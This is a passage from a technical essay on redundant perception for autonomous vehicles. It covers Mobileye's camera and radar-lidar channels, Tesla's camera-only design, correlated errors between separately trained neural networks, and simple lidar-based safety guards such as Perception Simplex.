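Multiplying hours by hours also treats two failures as coinciding whenever they fall in the same hour. If failures struck at random and lasted ten seconds each, they would overlap only about once in 18 billion hours, so Weast's figure would be too pessimistic. But perception failures happen when the car meets a difficult scene, and both channels meet it at the same moment. If c were 830 here too, both channels would fail together about once in 120,000 hours. That is twelve times better than one channel but only 2.4 times better than Weast's human driver.

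Weast gives no failure data for either channel. He argues that they are independent because different sensors have different weaknesses. This is true in darkness, but much less so with spray, dirt and small objects.

### What Mobileye has built

Mobileye began with two separate fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison is reasonable for software bugs, but it fits perception less well because both sets of sensors operate in the same surroundings, where a single external condition can impair them both.

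Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* presents the first cars to combine both channels, with an unedited 40-minute video of a night drive through Jerusalem. The car handles jaywalkers and a difficult left turn without trouble. The video shows that the combination can drive, but it isn't evidence of how often both channels fail, because even a channel much worse than Weast's would probably get through 40 minutes without a serious miss.

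By 2026 the system, Mobileye Drive, was in wider use. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports more than 100 Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans equipped with it in pilot programmes in the United States and Europe. In June, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would also run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027. It plans to start with about 100 vehicles and reach about 17,000 over five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026).

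Mobileye still makes the same reliability claim. Its *True Redundancy* compares the hundreds of millions of hours of data needed to validate a fused system with the tens of thousands of hours needed for each of its two channels. That comparison is valid only if the channels fail almost independently. Mobileye's public descriptions of the system do not give the number of joint misses, the miss rate of either channel or an estimate of c.

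The vans in the pilots can supply a joint count of failures, which the two original fleets could not, because a camera-only car and a radar-lidar car never meet exactly the same scene. If 100 vans drive 2,000 hours a year each, and each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, each channel will fail about 20 times in a year. Independent channels would almost certainly never fail together in that time. With c at 830, the two channels would fail together once or twice. A year of records could therefore reveal strong dependence if someone checked them against an account of the road that relied on neither channel. Pulse 2.0's *Mobileye To Establish Vertically Integrated Robotaxi Business In U.S. City In 2027* quotes the company as promising more technical details at an investor event before the end of 2026, where it could publish such figures.

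### The argument over cameras alone

Tesla takes the opposite view and uses only cameras. It began building cars without radar in 2021 and without ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and said anyone relying on it was doomed. On this view, people drive with their eyes, so the hard part is interpreting images, and money spent on other sensors is wasted.

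Musk also claimed in 2025 that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data conflict with the cameras', according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Such conflicts do need careful handling. A radar echo from a bridge can make a car brake unnecessarily, and if the software learns to give radar less weight, it may ignore a real obstacle. But removing the radar doesn't resolve the uncertainty. When a camera misses a stopped lorry and the radar detects it, the conflict is the only sign that something is wrong. Without the radar, the car drives into the lorry.

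On 3 October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. In a post reproduced by Lambert, Musk said the main remaining problem was how to avoid running over pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025. He takes Musk's remark as an admission that cameras are weak in the conditions where lidar and radar are strong. Earlier in 2026, Musk had presented images from Tesla's cameras as evidence that the cameras work at night and in strong glare.

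Lambert is right about cameras but too optimistic about lidar and radar. A kitten 15 centimetres tall covers about 18 pixels from top to bottom at 30 metres. That would be plenty in daylight, but on dark tarmac those pixels may be nearly the same shade as the ones around them. A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart gets about three rows of echoes from the kitten, whatever its colour. That is better evidence, but the software must still distinguish a kitten from a plastic bag using a few points just above the road. A kitten's radar echo is tiny. DonanımHaber also mentions a cat that ended up under a Waymo car, which had cameras, lidar and radar. Musk's remark was about animals, so it doesn't show how often Tesla's cameras miss pedestrians, who are much larger.

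In the August talk, Dolgov argued for Waymo's use of several sensors but accepted part of Tesla's case, that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or for a system that assists one. For a car much safer than any human, he argued, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each additional nine of reliability, as in going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times as much work as the last, so a company that picks the technology with the best early demonstrations may discover its limits only after years of effort. In one of his examples, children chased a dog down an unlit street, and the camera image was almost useless while the lidar image was sharp.

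These examples show that lidar can detect people whom a camera misses, but Waymo chose the examples, so they don't show how often lidar makes a difference. Waymo also cites its record of more than 200 million driverless miles. That record reflects the whole system, including its maps, software and choice of cities, and Waymo has not run a comparable fleet with cameras alone.

Tesla's mileage can't settle the question either. Waymo has driven 220 million driverless miles and Tesla 380,000, according to Carscoops. At the American average of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, human drivers would have about two over Waymo's distance and 0.004 over Tesla's. Even at ten times the human rate, Tesla would probably have had none.

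A fair test would use cars that already carry every sensor. A company could run a camera-only perception system on the images those cars recorded, compare its output with carefully labelled scenes, and count the important objects that it missed but the lidar caught. Waymo has the recordings for this and a strong commercial reason to publish a favourable result.

Tesla's camera-only design also makes missed objects harder to catch, even if the cameras are excellent, because any second channel has to use the same kind of sensor, and often the same images. The second channel can run different software, but if glare hides a person in the image, neither channel can detect her.

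### What the extra sensors cost

Cost was once the strongest argument against lidar. In January 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, claimed that a single top-of-the-range unit had cost more than $75,000 a few years earlier and that Waymo had cut this by over 90 per cent. In November 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a lidar for ordinary cars that would cost under $200 and go on sale in 2025. A robotaxi needs several units, some with a longer range, so the price of one unit understates the cost of a full set.

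Innoviz (2026), which supplies Mobileye, reports that Mobileye Drive currently has nine lidars per vehicle, besides its imaging radars and cameras, or about 153,000 lidars for 17,000 robotaxis. DonanımHaber lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. Innoviz does not disclose the price of the lidars in Mobileye Drive. At an assumed $500 each, the nine lidars would add $4,500 to the cost of a vehicle, and at $1,000 they would add $9,000. A robotaxi that works all day can spread this cost over many thousands of trips, while the buyer of a private car has to pay it upfront. This is one reason the same hardware can make sense for Waymo but not for a company that sells cars to families.

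Power matters less. If each lidar draws 20 watts, nine draw 180 watts. An electric car that averages 30 kilometres an hour in a city and uses 200 watt-hours per kilometre draws about 6 kilowatts, so the lidars add 3 per cent. A second computer for the second channel could easily draw more. At an assumed 500 watts, it would add about 8 per cent and shorten the car's range.

Sensors need continuing calibration. If a knock turns a sensor by half a degree, it will place an object 100 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side, enough to make a cyclist appear in the wrong lane. Sensors that feed one model must also be synchronised. A delay of 50 milliseconds between camera and lidar shifts an object moving past at 15 metres per second by 75 centimetres, and the fusion software may then treat it as two objects. Separate channels tolerate these errors better because each has to be accurate only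 relative to the car, though a bent roof rack can still misalign both.

The largest expense is probably developing two complete perception systems, each good enough to drive on its own. Jha and colleagues expected the second to be worse than the first because it would get less money and less testing. Mobileye can spread the expense of the camera channel over two products by also selling it alone as SuperVision, a driver-assistance system, but this doesn't help the radar-lidar channel. By the end of 2025, carmakers had built more than 230 million vehicles with Mobileye's EyeQ chips, most of them for simpler camera-based driver assistance. The radar-lidar channel is used in development cars and the hundred or so vans in the pilots and, if Mobileye's plans succeed, will be in about 17,000 robotaxis by the early 2030s. Its engineers will have seen far fewer strange objects, even though this channel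 has to catch whatever the cameras miss.

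## Different perception software on the same sensors

The cheapest way to add diversity to a perception system is to run a second program on data from the existing sensors, which avoids buying a second set. The second program might use a different architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers), different training images or a different algorithm, and the car brakes if either program reports a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby list diversity among the ways to reduce the trust that a guard must place in learned perception.

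### The limit set by the sensors

No perception software can detect an object that the sensors did not record. A typical camera gives each pixel a brightness from 0 to 255. If a low sun drives every pixel on and around a pedestrian to 255, the image is the same as it would be without her. A second program reading that image cannot detect her, just as a safety system that shares the primary world model cannot detect an object missing from that model.

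Suppose the first program misses 110 pedestrians in a million encounters, and the sensors recorded no trace of 20 of them. Even a perfect second program using the same sensors would miss those 20, so adding it could reduce the misses by a factor of 5.5 at most.

The limit can also come from software that both programs share. Many systems shrink camera images before analysing them. A pedestrian 100 metres away who is 18 pixels wide in the original is four or five pixels wide once the image is shrunk to a quarter of its width. If both programs receive the shrunken image, neither can use the lost detail, so the second program should take its data as close to the sensor as possible.

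Within this limit, a second program could still catch many objects that the first one misses. The cameras almost certainly recorded the overturned truck in Taiwan, and better or merely different software might have detected it.

### Why separately trained networks err together

Networks learn from examples, so they tend to be weak where examples are scarce. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network cannot label the dog correctly. A second network trained on Cityscapes has the same gap, whatever its architecture. Training the second network on separately collected images helps only if those images cover what the first collection lacks. If two companies both film in summer, for example, their collections will both contain few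 pedestrians in winter coats.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found a gap of this kind in two well-known detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN. Both rarely detected small pedestrians, which the study attributes to a lack of small objects in their training data. A pedestrian who appears small in a road image is usually far away or a child.

Labels are another shared source of error. To save time, companies often have an existing detector propose the boxes around objects and pay people to correct them. If the detector misses a person and the annotator doesn't notice, the training data mark that patch as background, and training penalises any network that detects her there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked the labels of four standard datasets, including Cityscapes, and found that the corrected labels consistently left out fewer objects than the originals.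 Two companies that film in different cities but use the same labelling tool can still train their networks to miss the same kinds of objects.

Developers also usually build a detector on a backbone, a network already trained on a huge general collection of images to turn pixels into useful features. If a backbone barely distinguishes a grey coat from concrete, every detector built on it starts with that weakness.

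Two perception systems with separate training images, labels and backbones would both still have difficulty with scenes that are hard for any method, such as when a distant pedestrian is half hidden by a van at dusk.

### The 2021 experiments

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much the errors still overlap when developers build the networks separately. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (EMNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). The two networks in a pair learned from either the same images or separate halves, and their architectures and methods of setting initial weights could be the same or different. The table gives the correlation between their errors, averaged over ten runs.

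| What differs between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Images, architecture and method of setting weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only the training images made a clear difference to how often two networks misread the same letter. When one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about 74 per cent of the time if they had been trained on the same images, and about 62 per cent of the time if they had not. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 10 per cent.

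Training the networks on separate images made their errors less correlated, but it did not reduce how often both were wrong, because each network was also less accurate, at 89.6 per cent on letters instead of 91.2. The accuracies and correlations together imply that both networks misread about 6.5 per cent of letters in either case. On the photographs, separate images raised the joint error rate from about 22 to 26 per cent.

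The result for architecture is weaker than it looks, because the network counted as different was the same design with one extra layer. A designer can't infer from it how two programs that work on different principles would compare.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups by how confident the networks were. If difficulty alone explained the shared errors, the correlation between the networks' errors should have almost vanished within each group. In the least confident group it fell to about 0.25, still too high for independence. In the most confident group it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. A guard could not detect such errors from either network's confidence. Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers on mislabeled images.

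Another approach is to penalise a network during training when it repeats another network's mistake. A mild penalty on a pair of letter-recognition networks lowered their correlation to about 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy by almost one point, from 93.5 per cent. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to 72 per cent. In groups of five, the strongest penalty left one network right only 39 per cent of the time. Under penalties this severe, the correlation falls mainly because some of the networks have become inaccurate.

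Without any penalty, all five networks in a group misread the same letter about 4 per cent of the time. Five equally accurate networks with independent errors would do so about three times in a million.

Different inputs helped more than different training. In the last experiment, five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3 per cent of the digits, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent if the networks had been independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like these would cut the test data a company needs by a factor of ten at best. They warn that their findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically as well as in viewpoint. They also leave open whether the penalty would help in real traffic, where the tasks are much harder.

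### Object detectors in simulated traffic

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran up to seven published detectors on 2,000 images from a car's camera in CARLA, a driving simulator that records exactly where every object is. They counted an error whenever a detector missed or misclassified an object, or reported one that wasn't there.

One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on about 19 per cent of the objects. YOLOv8n and a second detector, RT-DETR, were both wrong on about 10 per cent. With four detectors, all were wrong on 5.0 per cent, and adding a fifth reduced this only to 4.4 per cent. If each detector had erred independently on one object in five, all five would have been wrong on about 0.03 per cent.

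The overlap in errors depended heavily on which detectors were paired. Their figures imply that when one of two detectors from the YOLO family (YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n) made an error, the other made the same one roughly 77 per cent of the time. For FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs, the figure was about 36 per cent. For independent detectors it would have been near 20 per cent. But design is an imperfect guide to overlap, so a designer has to measure it for the actual pair. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of backbone, yet their errors overlapped slightly less than those of RetinaNet and SSD, which use different types.

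Nagao and Machida also gave one detector several viewpoints, using cameras 30 to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. YOLOv8n with five cameras left about as many errors unrecovered as two different detectors with one camera. The comparison is slightly biased against the multi-camera setup, because they judged the side views by what the centre camera could see.

If all the detectors miss an object, no way of combining their outputs can recover it. Accepting every detection recovers objects that only some detectors miss, but it also keeps every detector's false detections. The five detectors combined this way scored 0.563 on average precision, a standard measure that is lowered by both misses and false detections, while RetinaNet alone scored 0.588.

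### When the label is wrong

Measured overlap can exaggerate the problem, because two networks also appear to fail together when both are right and the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset, using 66 networks trained on its labels. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 images, or 3.8 per cent. Later annotators had reached a clear verdict on 1,833 of these, of which 61 per cent had a wrong label and another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects.

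Of the images that all 66 networks got wrong, only 11 per cent, about 200, showed a single, correctly labelled object. The shared blind spot is therefore about 0.4 per cent of the collection, not 3.8 per cent. That is still far more than chance would produce, since 66 networks that failed independently would almost never all miss the same image.

Bad labels can also hide shared misses, so a company should have people check every apparent joint failure and search for objects in images where the label and both programs indicate no objects.

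### Inputs designed to fool a network

The same overlap helps an attacker who uses adversarial examples. These can be physical changes to a scene as well as altered image files. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that the software takes them for a lane marking. An input made to fool one network often fools others, which researchers call transfer. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data come to rely on similar cues, including faint patterns that people never notice. An alteration that disrupts such a cue can affect every network that uses it.

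Because attacks can transfer between networks, an attacker without a copy of the car's software may succeed by developing the attack on a similar public network. Transfer often fails, and it tends to be weaker between networks that differ more. Even so, measured miss rates are of little use for judging this risk, because they describe the scenes a car happens to meet, and an attacker looks for scenes in which both programs fail.

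### Evidence from language models

Language models provide evidence on a larger scale, because hundreds of them, from many companies, have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard with four-choice questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

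On the HuggingFace questions, models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

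Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They started from error consistency, a standard way to compare the mistakes of two image classifiers. It takes the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, c, and compares it with the share e expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

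κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

A κ of zero means that the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. For two equally accurate models, κ equals the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues used. The correction for chance matters because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 per cent of cases.

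Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, comparing only models from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a quite different architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

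Goel and colleagues also studied models that judge other models' answers, a job much like a guard's. The nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often better, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Similarly, a second detector that misses the same object as the first will wrongly confirm that the lane is empty.

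These results apply only in part to perception. The figures from Kim and colleagues cover only cases where both models are wrong. Two models that both miss a pedestrian always give the same wrong answer, "nothing there", so what matters is how often both are wrong. More similar mistakes also don't necessarily mean more joint failures. If two models' error rates each fall from 10 to 1 per cent while κ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, their joint error rate still falls from 4.6 to 0.7 per cent, although the second model adds less benefit than before. The models in both studies are also old now, and neither study tested vision.

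An ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, may do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet 98.4 per cent of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. A car that brakes when any one of its perception programs reports an object doesn't use a majority vote, so it avoids this particular loss.

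Running the same model again adds the least protection. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models three times each on following paths through a picture. Agreement between runs, measured by κ, was 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

### Making the programs differ, and checking that they do

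Two programs are most likely to fail in different scenes if they detect different things. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a face detector might do better where a whole-body detector fails because of winter clothing. The face detector would fail when people face away from the car, but those are different scenes. A program that reports anything rising above the road surface, without identifying it, would not depend on clothing.

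The second program should also be trained on data from different cities and seasons, labeled by people who never saw the first program's bounding boxes. Its developers should avoid training it on the first program's output, a common shortcut that copies the first program's omissions along with its skill. Using a different backbone, or none, removes another shared component. Separate teams help mainly because they are likely to make these choices differently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with programmers showed that separation alone is not enough.

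*LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between human and machine errors in recognising images, compared with about 0.6 for the separately trained pairs in the 2021 experiments. The images were different, so the gap is only suggestive, but a network's mistakes seem to overlap less with a person's than with another network's.

Sharing sensors makes measurement easier, because a company can replay old recordings through both programs without more driving. Suppose that each program misses 200 of 10,000 carefully labelled pedestrians, and that both miss 80 of them. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four. Here κ is 0.39, and the second program catches 60 per cent of what the first one misses. The count of 80 has a margin of about 18 either way, which is small enough for this purpose. With only a few joint misses, κ would be very uncertain, a problem that *Quantifying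 Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses.

Engineers still can't tell from a single κ which scenes to work on. *WorkIng* (2026) is a collection of highway work-zone scenes, sorted into those where three detectors all do well, those where all do badly, and those where one succeeds and another fails. A second program helps in the last group, while scenes where all do badly need new data or new sensors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relates each disagreement between a camera detector and a lidar detector about an object to that object's attributes. Engineers could do the same for two camera programs.

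Disagreement between models is a useful sign of a hard image, even without labels. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compared three large pretrained vision models by checking which other images each one treats as most similar to a given picture. All three classified the picture correctly only 24 per cent of the time when their choices hardly overlapped, and 68 per cent of the time when the choices overlapped much more. At least one model was therefore still wrong in almost a third of the cases with high agreement.

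### What a second program costs

Running a second program mainly takes more computing power. Suppose a car's cameras deliver 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per frame, and the first program needs 30 of them. A second program of the same size won't fit on the same processor. Sharing one backbone between the two programs reduces the computation. If the backbone takes 25 of the 30 milliseconds, a second detector on top of it adds only 5, but both detectors then miss whatever the backbone fails to represent.

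Independent labels are expensive too. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling one road image by hand takes 5 to 90 minutes, or about €0.78 to €22.50 at 2019 German wages. A new training set of a million images would cost between €780,000 and €22.5 million. Automatic labelling would cost less, but if both programs are trained on the same tool's labels, both will learn its mistakes.

As long as the cars are on the road, the company has to retrain and retest both programs whenever it changes a camera or enters a new city. Every update to either program can also change which pedestrians both miss, so the engineers have to replay the recordings and recount the joint misses before relying on the old figure.

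## A separate, simpler world model for the guard

A second perception program as capable as the first is expensive to retest and to label data for, and it tends to fail in the same scenes. A guard can use a much simpler program because it only has to keep the car out of the space a cyclist occupies. The primary system also has to recognise when she is looking over her shoulder, because it plans around what she will probably do next.

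### What the guard can leave out

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, work out the minimum a guard needs. They treat each obstacle as a set of points on the ground. A path avoids every obstacle exactly when it avoids the union of those sets, so the guard can work with the union alone, without identifying the obstacles or separating one from the next.

The guard needs an obstacle's height only to decide whether the car can pass underneath. It can ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because a car that doesn't hit the obstacle won't hit what is behind it. So the guard only has to track the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It needs a firm limit only on how far it may overestimate a distance, because overestimating can cause a crash, while underestimating makes the ride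 somewhat less comfortable.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar guard that perceives objects without distinguishing their types and surrounds each with a conservative "safety box". In one of their examples, the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A guard that detects only an obstruction could have the car change lanes as a precaution, before the emergency backup brakes hard.

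Leaving out the type of object makes it harder to choose the size of the box. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay takes three seconds to stop. Someone jogging at 3 metres per second covers 9 metres in that time. If the guard can't distinguish people from lampposts, it has to allow 9 metres around every lamppost, and the car could hardly use a city street.

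The guard can shrink the boxes by measuring movement and assuming that a stationary object will speed up only gently. At half a metre per second squared, the allowance is 2.25 metres, which no longer covers a child who suddenly runs. RSS involves the same compromise, because it limits what hidden road users can reasonably be expected to do.

### From listed objects to free space

The guard can record occupied space in an occupancy grid, using lidar data and no object detector. If a pulse returns from 30 metres away, something at 30 metres reflected it and nothing blocked it on the way. The software can mark the cell at 30 metres as occupied, the cells before it as free and the cells behind it as unknown.

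With this grid, the guard can apply the stricter rule described earlier, that every cell within stopping distance must be shown to be free. If the primary system misses a pedestrian, the grid still won't show her cell as free, because no pulse will have passed through her, so the car will slow down.

A flat grid can make this proof look stronger than it is because it ignores height. A pulse that crosses a cell 1.5 metres above the road doesn't rule out a child crouching below it. Pulses that hit the road are better evidence. If the lidar is 2 metres high, a pulse that hits the road 30 metres ahead passes 20 centimetres above the surface at 27 metres, so nothing taller than that can be standing at that point.

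Many guards with occupancy grids use a weaker rule. They raise an alarm about occupied cells that match no object on the primary system's list, but not about cells without echoes. Such a guard can catch a pedestrian whom the lidar detected and the primary system missed, but not one whose coat absorbed the lidar pulses. A guard that required proof of free space could catch that pedestrian.

### A lightweight grid with motion checks

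Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor of the weaker type in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*. They designed it at Intel to run on the modest processors that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. It takes a lidar scan and the primary system's object list as inputs.

The monitor discards echoes from the road and from anything the car can pass under. It sorts the rest into a grid 100 metres square with half-metre cells, and each echo raises the probability that its cell is occupied. It then enlarges the outline of every listed object to allow for measurement error. If a cell outside all the outlines has a probability above 0.8, the monitor reports a missed object. If no cell inside an object's outline reaches 0.8, it reports a ghost.

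A separate check uses an object's listed speed and heading, but no sensor data, to predict where the object should be a fraction of a second later. It raises an alarm if the listed position is too far from the prediction, or if getting there would take an impossible turn or an acceleration above 7 metres per second squared. This can expose a faulty track but not a missed object, because a missed object has no track.

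Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator by adding errors to a perfect object list. When they shifted objects away from the car by 0.7 metres or more, the grid caught over 90 per cent of the shifts in a scene with pedestrians. With 0.2-metre cells, it caught over 90 per cent of 0.4-metre shifts. On real lidar data from the nuScenes collection, detection levelled off at about 90 per cent because other objects partly or fully hid some of the shifted ones. The motion check reliably caught brief speed errors above 2 metres per second, but lasting ones only above 6 metres per second.

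The grid raised no false alarms until the noise in the listed positions reached about 0.3 metres, and the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5 per cent. On a low-power processor, the two checks took about 18 and 13 milliseconds.

None of these tests removed an object from the list, but they are still relevant to missed objects, because shifting an object far enough leaves its echoes unexplained, just as deleting it would. But the tests used the perfect list instead of a real primary system, so they can't show how often the monitor and a real detector would miss the same pedestrian. If both use the same lidar, neither will have data on anything the lidar fails to record.

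### Separating obstacles from the road

The first step, discarding echoes from the road, is harder than it sounds because roads slope and dip, and a low obstacle can look much like a rise in the surface. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) admit in a second paper, *Safe Perception*, that they had assumed this step was easy in their earlier designs, and they build a new monitor around it.

The new monitor arranges the lidar echoes as an image, with one row for each laser, and works up each column from the lowest row. While the slope from one echo to the next stays below 5 degrees, it treats the echoes as road. A steeper rise marks an obstacle, and the last echo before it gives the height of the road there. The monitor then gives every echo an obstacle score, which is 1 for an echo well above the road but too low to drive under, 0 for one on the road, and in between for doubtful cases.

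Echoes that score above 0.9 always stay. Those between 0.5 and 0.9 stay only if a neural network supports them. One network estimates from the lidar data which patches of ground are occupied, and another labels the pixels of the camera image. Because the networks can't remove echoes that score above 0.9, an obstacle that the height rule has clearly found stays even if a network misses it. The remaining echoes go into a grid, which the monitor compares with the object list as before.

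Buerkle and colleagues tested this on road recordings published by Lyft. They counted only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The primary system was PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data and reports those above a chosen confidence threshold.

| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
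| PointPillars, threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| Height rule alone, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Height rule alone, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Height rule with both networks | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars at 0.3 with the full monitor | 4 | 85 |

At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars missed a cyclist in plain view, and at a slightly higher threshold, it missed a truck directly ahead. The monitor detected both. The monitor missed four objects, all vehicles largely hidden behind others that it had detected.

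The networks reduced the misses from 15 to 4 while adding only 18 false alarms. But a safety case that doesn't rely on machine learning can use only the height rule, which missed 15 of 3,046 objects, or about one in 200. Most of these were probably also hard to see, but the miss rate is still far too high for a car.

The false alarms would also be frequent on the road, although they make up under 2 per cent of the monitor's detections. If each frame contained three relevant objects on average, the 59 false alarms would be spread over about 1,000 frames, or one in every 17. At several frames a second, a car that braked for every false alarm would be unusable. Some came from spray behind another car, overhanging branches, and bushes at the edge of the road. A car could ignore false alarms that last for only one frame.

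The monitor used the same lidar data as PointPillars. Its occupancy network also closely follows PointPillars' design and was trained on the same recordings, so it probably shares some of PointPillars' blind spots. The height rule is the part of the monitor that works differently from PointPillars.

### Perception Simplex

Neither monitor comes with a statement of which obstacles it is certain to detect. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) derive such a statement for Depth Clustering, a published lidar program. Simplex is an older idea from control engineering, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable one becomes unsafe.

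Depth Clustering also works upwards through each column of echoes. It calculates the slope between neighbouring echoes and reports an obstacle when the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees. If one pulse hits the road 29 metres ahead and the next hits something 30 metres ahead and 30 centimetres above the road, the line between them rises at about 17 degrees, so the program reports an obstacle. If the second echo were only 10 centimetres above the road, the slope would be about 6 degrees and the program would treat it as road. If a third pulse then hit the object directly above the second, the slope would change to vertical and the program would report an obstacle.

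Bansal and colleagues prove that, on a flat road with an upright obstacle and no measurement noise, the program detects the obstacle if and only if at least two pulses in a column hit it, or one hits it high enough for the slope to exceed the threshold. They extend the analysis to sloping obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, hills and noise. Since the angles of the lasers are known, the proof gives the minimum height that the program is sure to detect at each distance. They call this the detectability model. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum was under half a metre everywhere within 75 metres.

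The guarantee holds only if every pulse that hits something solid returns a measurable echo, the obstacle is wide enough for a pulse to hit it (about 17 centimetres at 75 metres), and at least one pulse hits the road in front of the obstacle.

The detectability model also yields a speed limit. If *D* is the distance at which the program is sure to detect an obstacle of the required height, less a safety margin, the car can stop in time as long as its speed stays below

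v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where *a* is its braking and *L* the delay before it brakes. In the simulated car, the required height was 0.75 metres, for the back of a saloon car. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of a hundredth of a second, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This implies that the coarse simulated lidar was sure to detect the car ahead only from about 21 metres. A hundredth of a second is very short for real brakes, and with half a second the limit falls to 52 kilometres per hour.

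While the car is driving, the guard compares the obstacles it has detected with the primary system's list and ignores any that the list covers. For each remaining obstacle, it works out whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes if they could. It deliberately leaves everything else to the primary system. If a deer jumps out and the primary system detects it, the guard won't intervene even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might be worse. The car therefore still needs a separate guard against bad plans.

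Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting each obstacle once per frame. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the detector's output. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found every one. In 153 cases the label was larger than the obstacle or offset from it, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two.

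Having no misses is a good result, but the test was small. Even if all 7,565 had been separate encounters, the result would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. They came from only 16 scenes, so the evidence is much weaker. The paper also gives no false alarm rate for this data.

In the simulator, the guard ran alongside Baidu's Apollo software while the car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and distances. The vehicle was deleted from Apollo's output to imitate a miss. The outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment as long as the speed was below the calculated limit, but the guarded car crashed more often above it. In a separate run with no faults and the other vehicle in the next lane, false alarms caused some extra braking but barely changed the car's speed.

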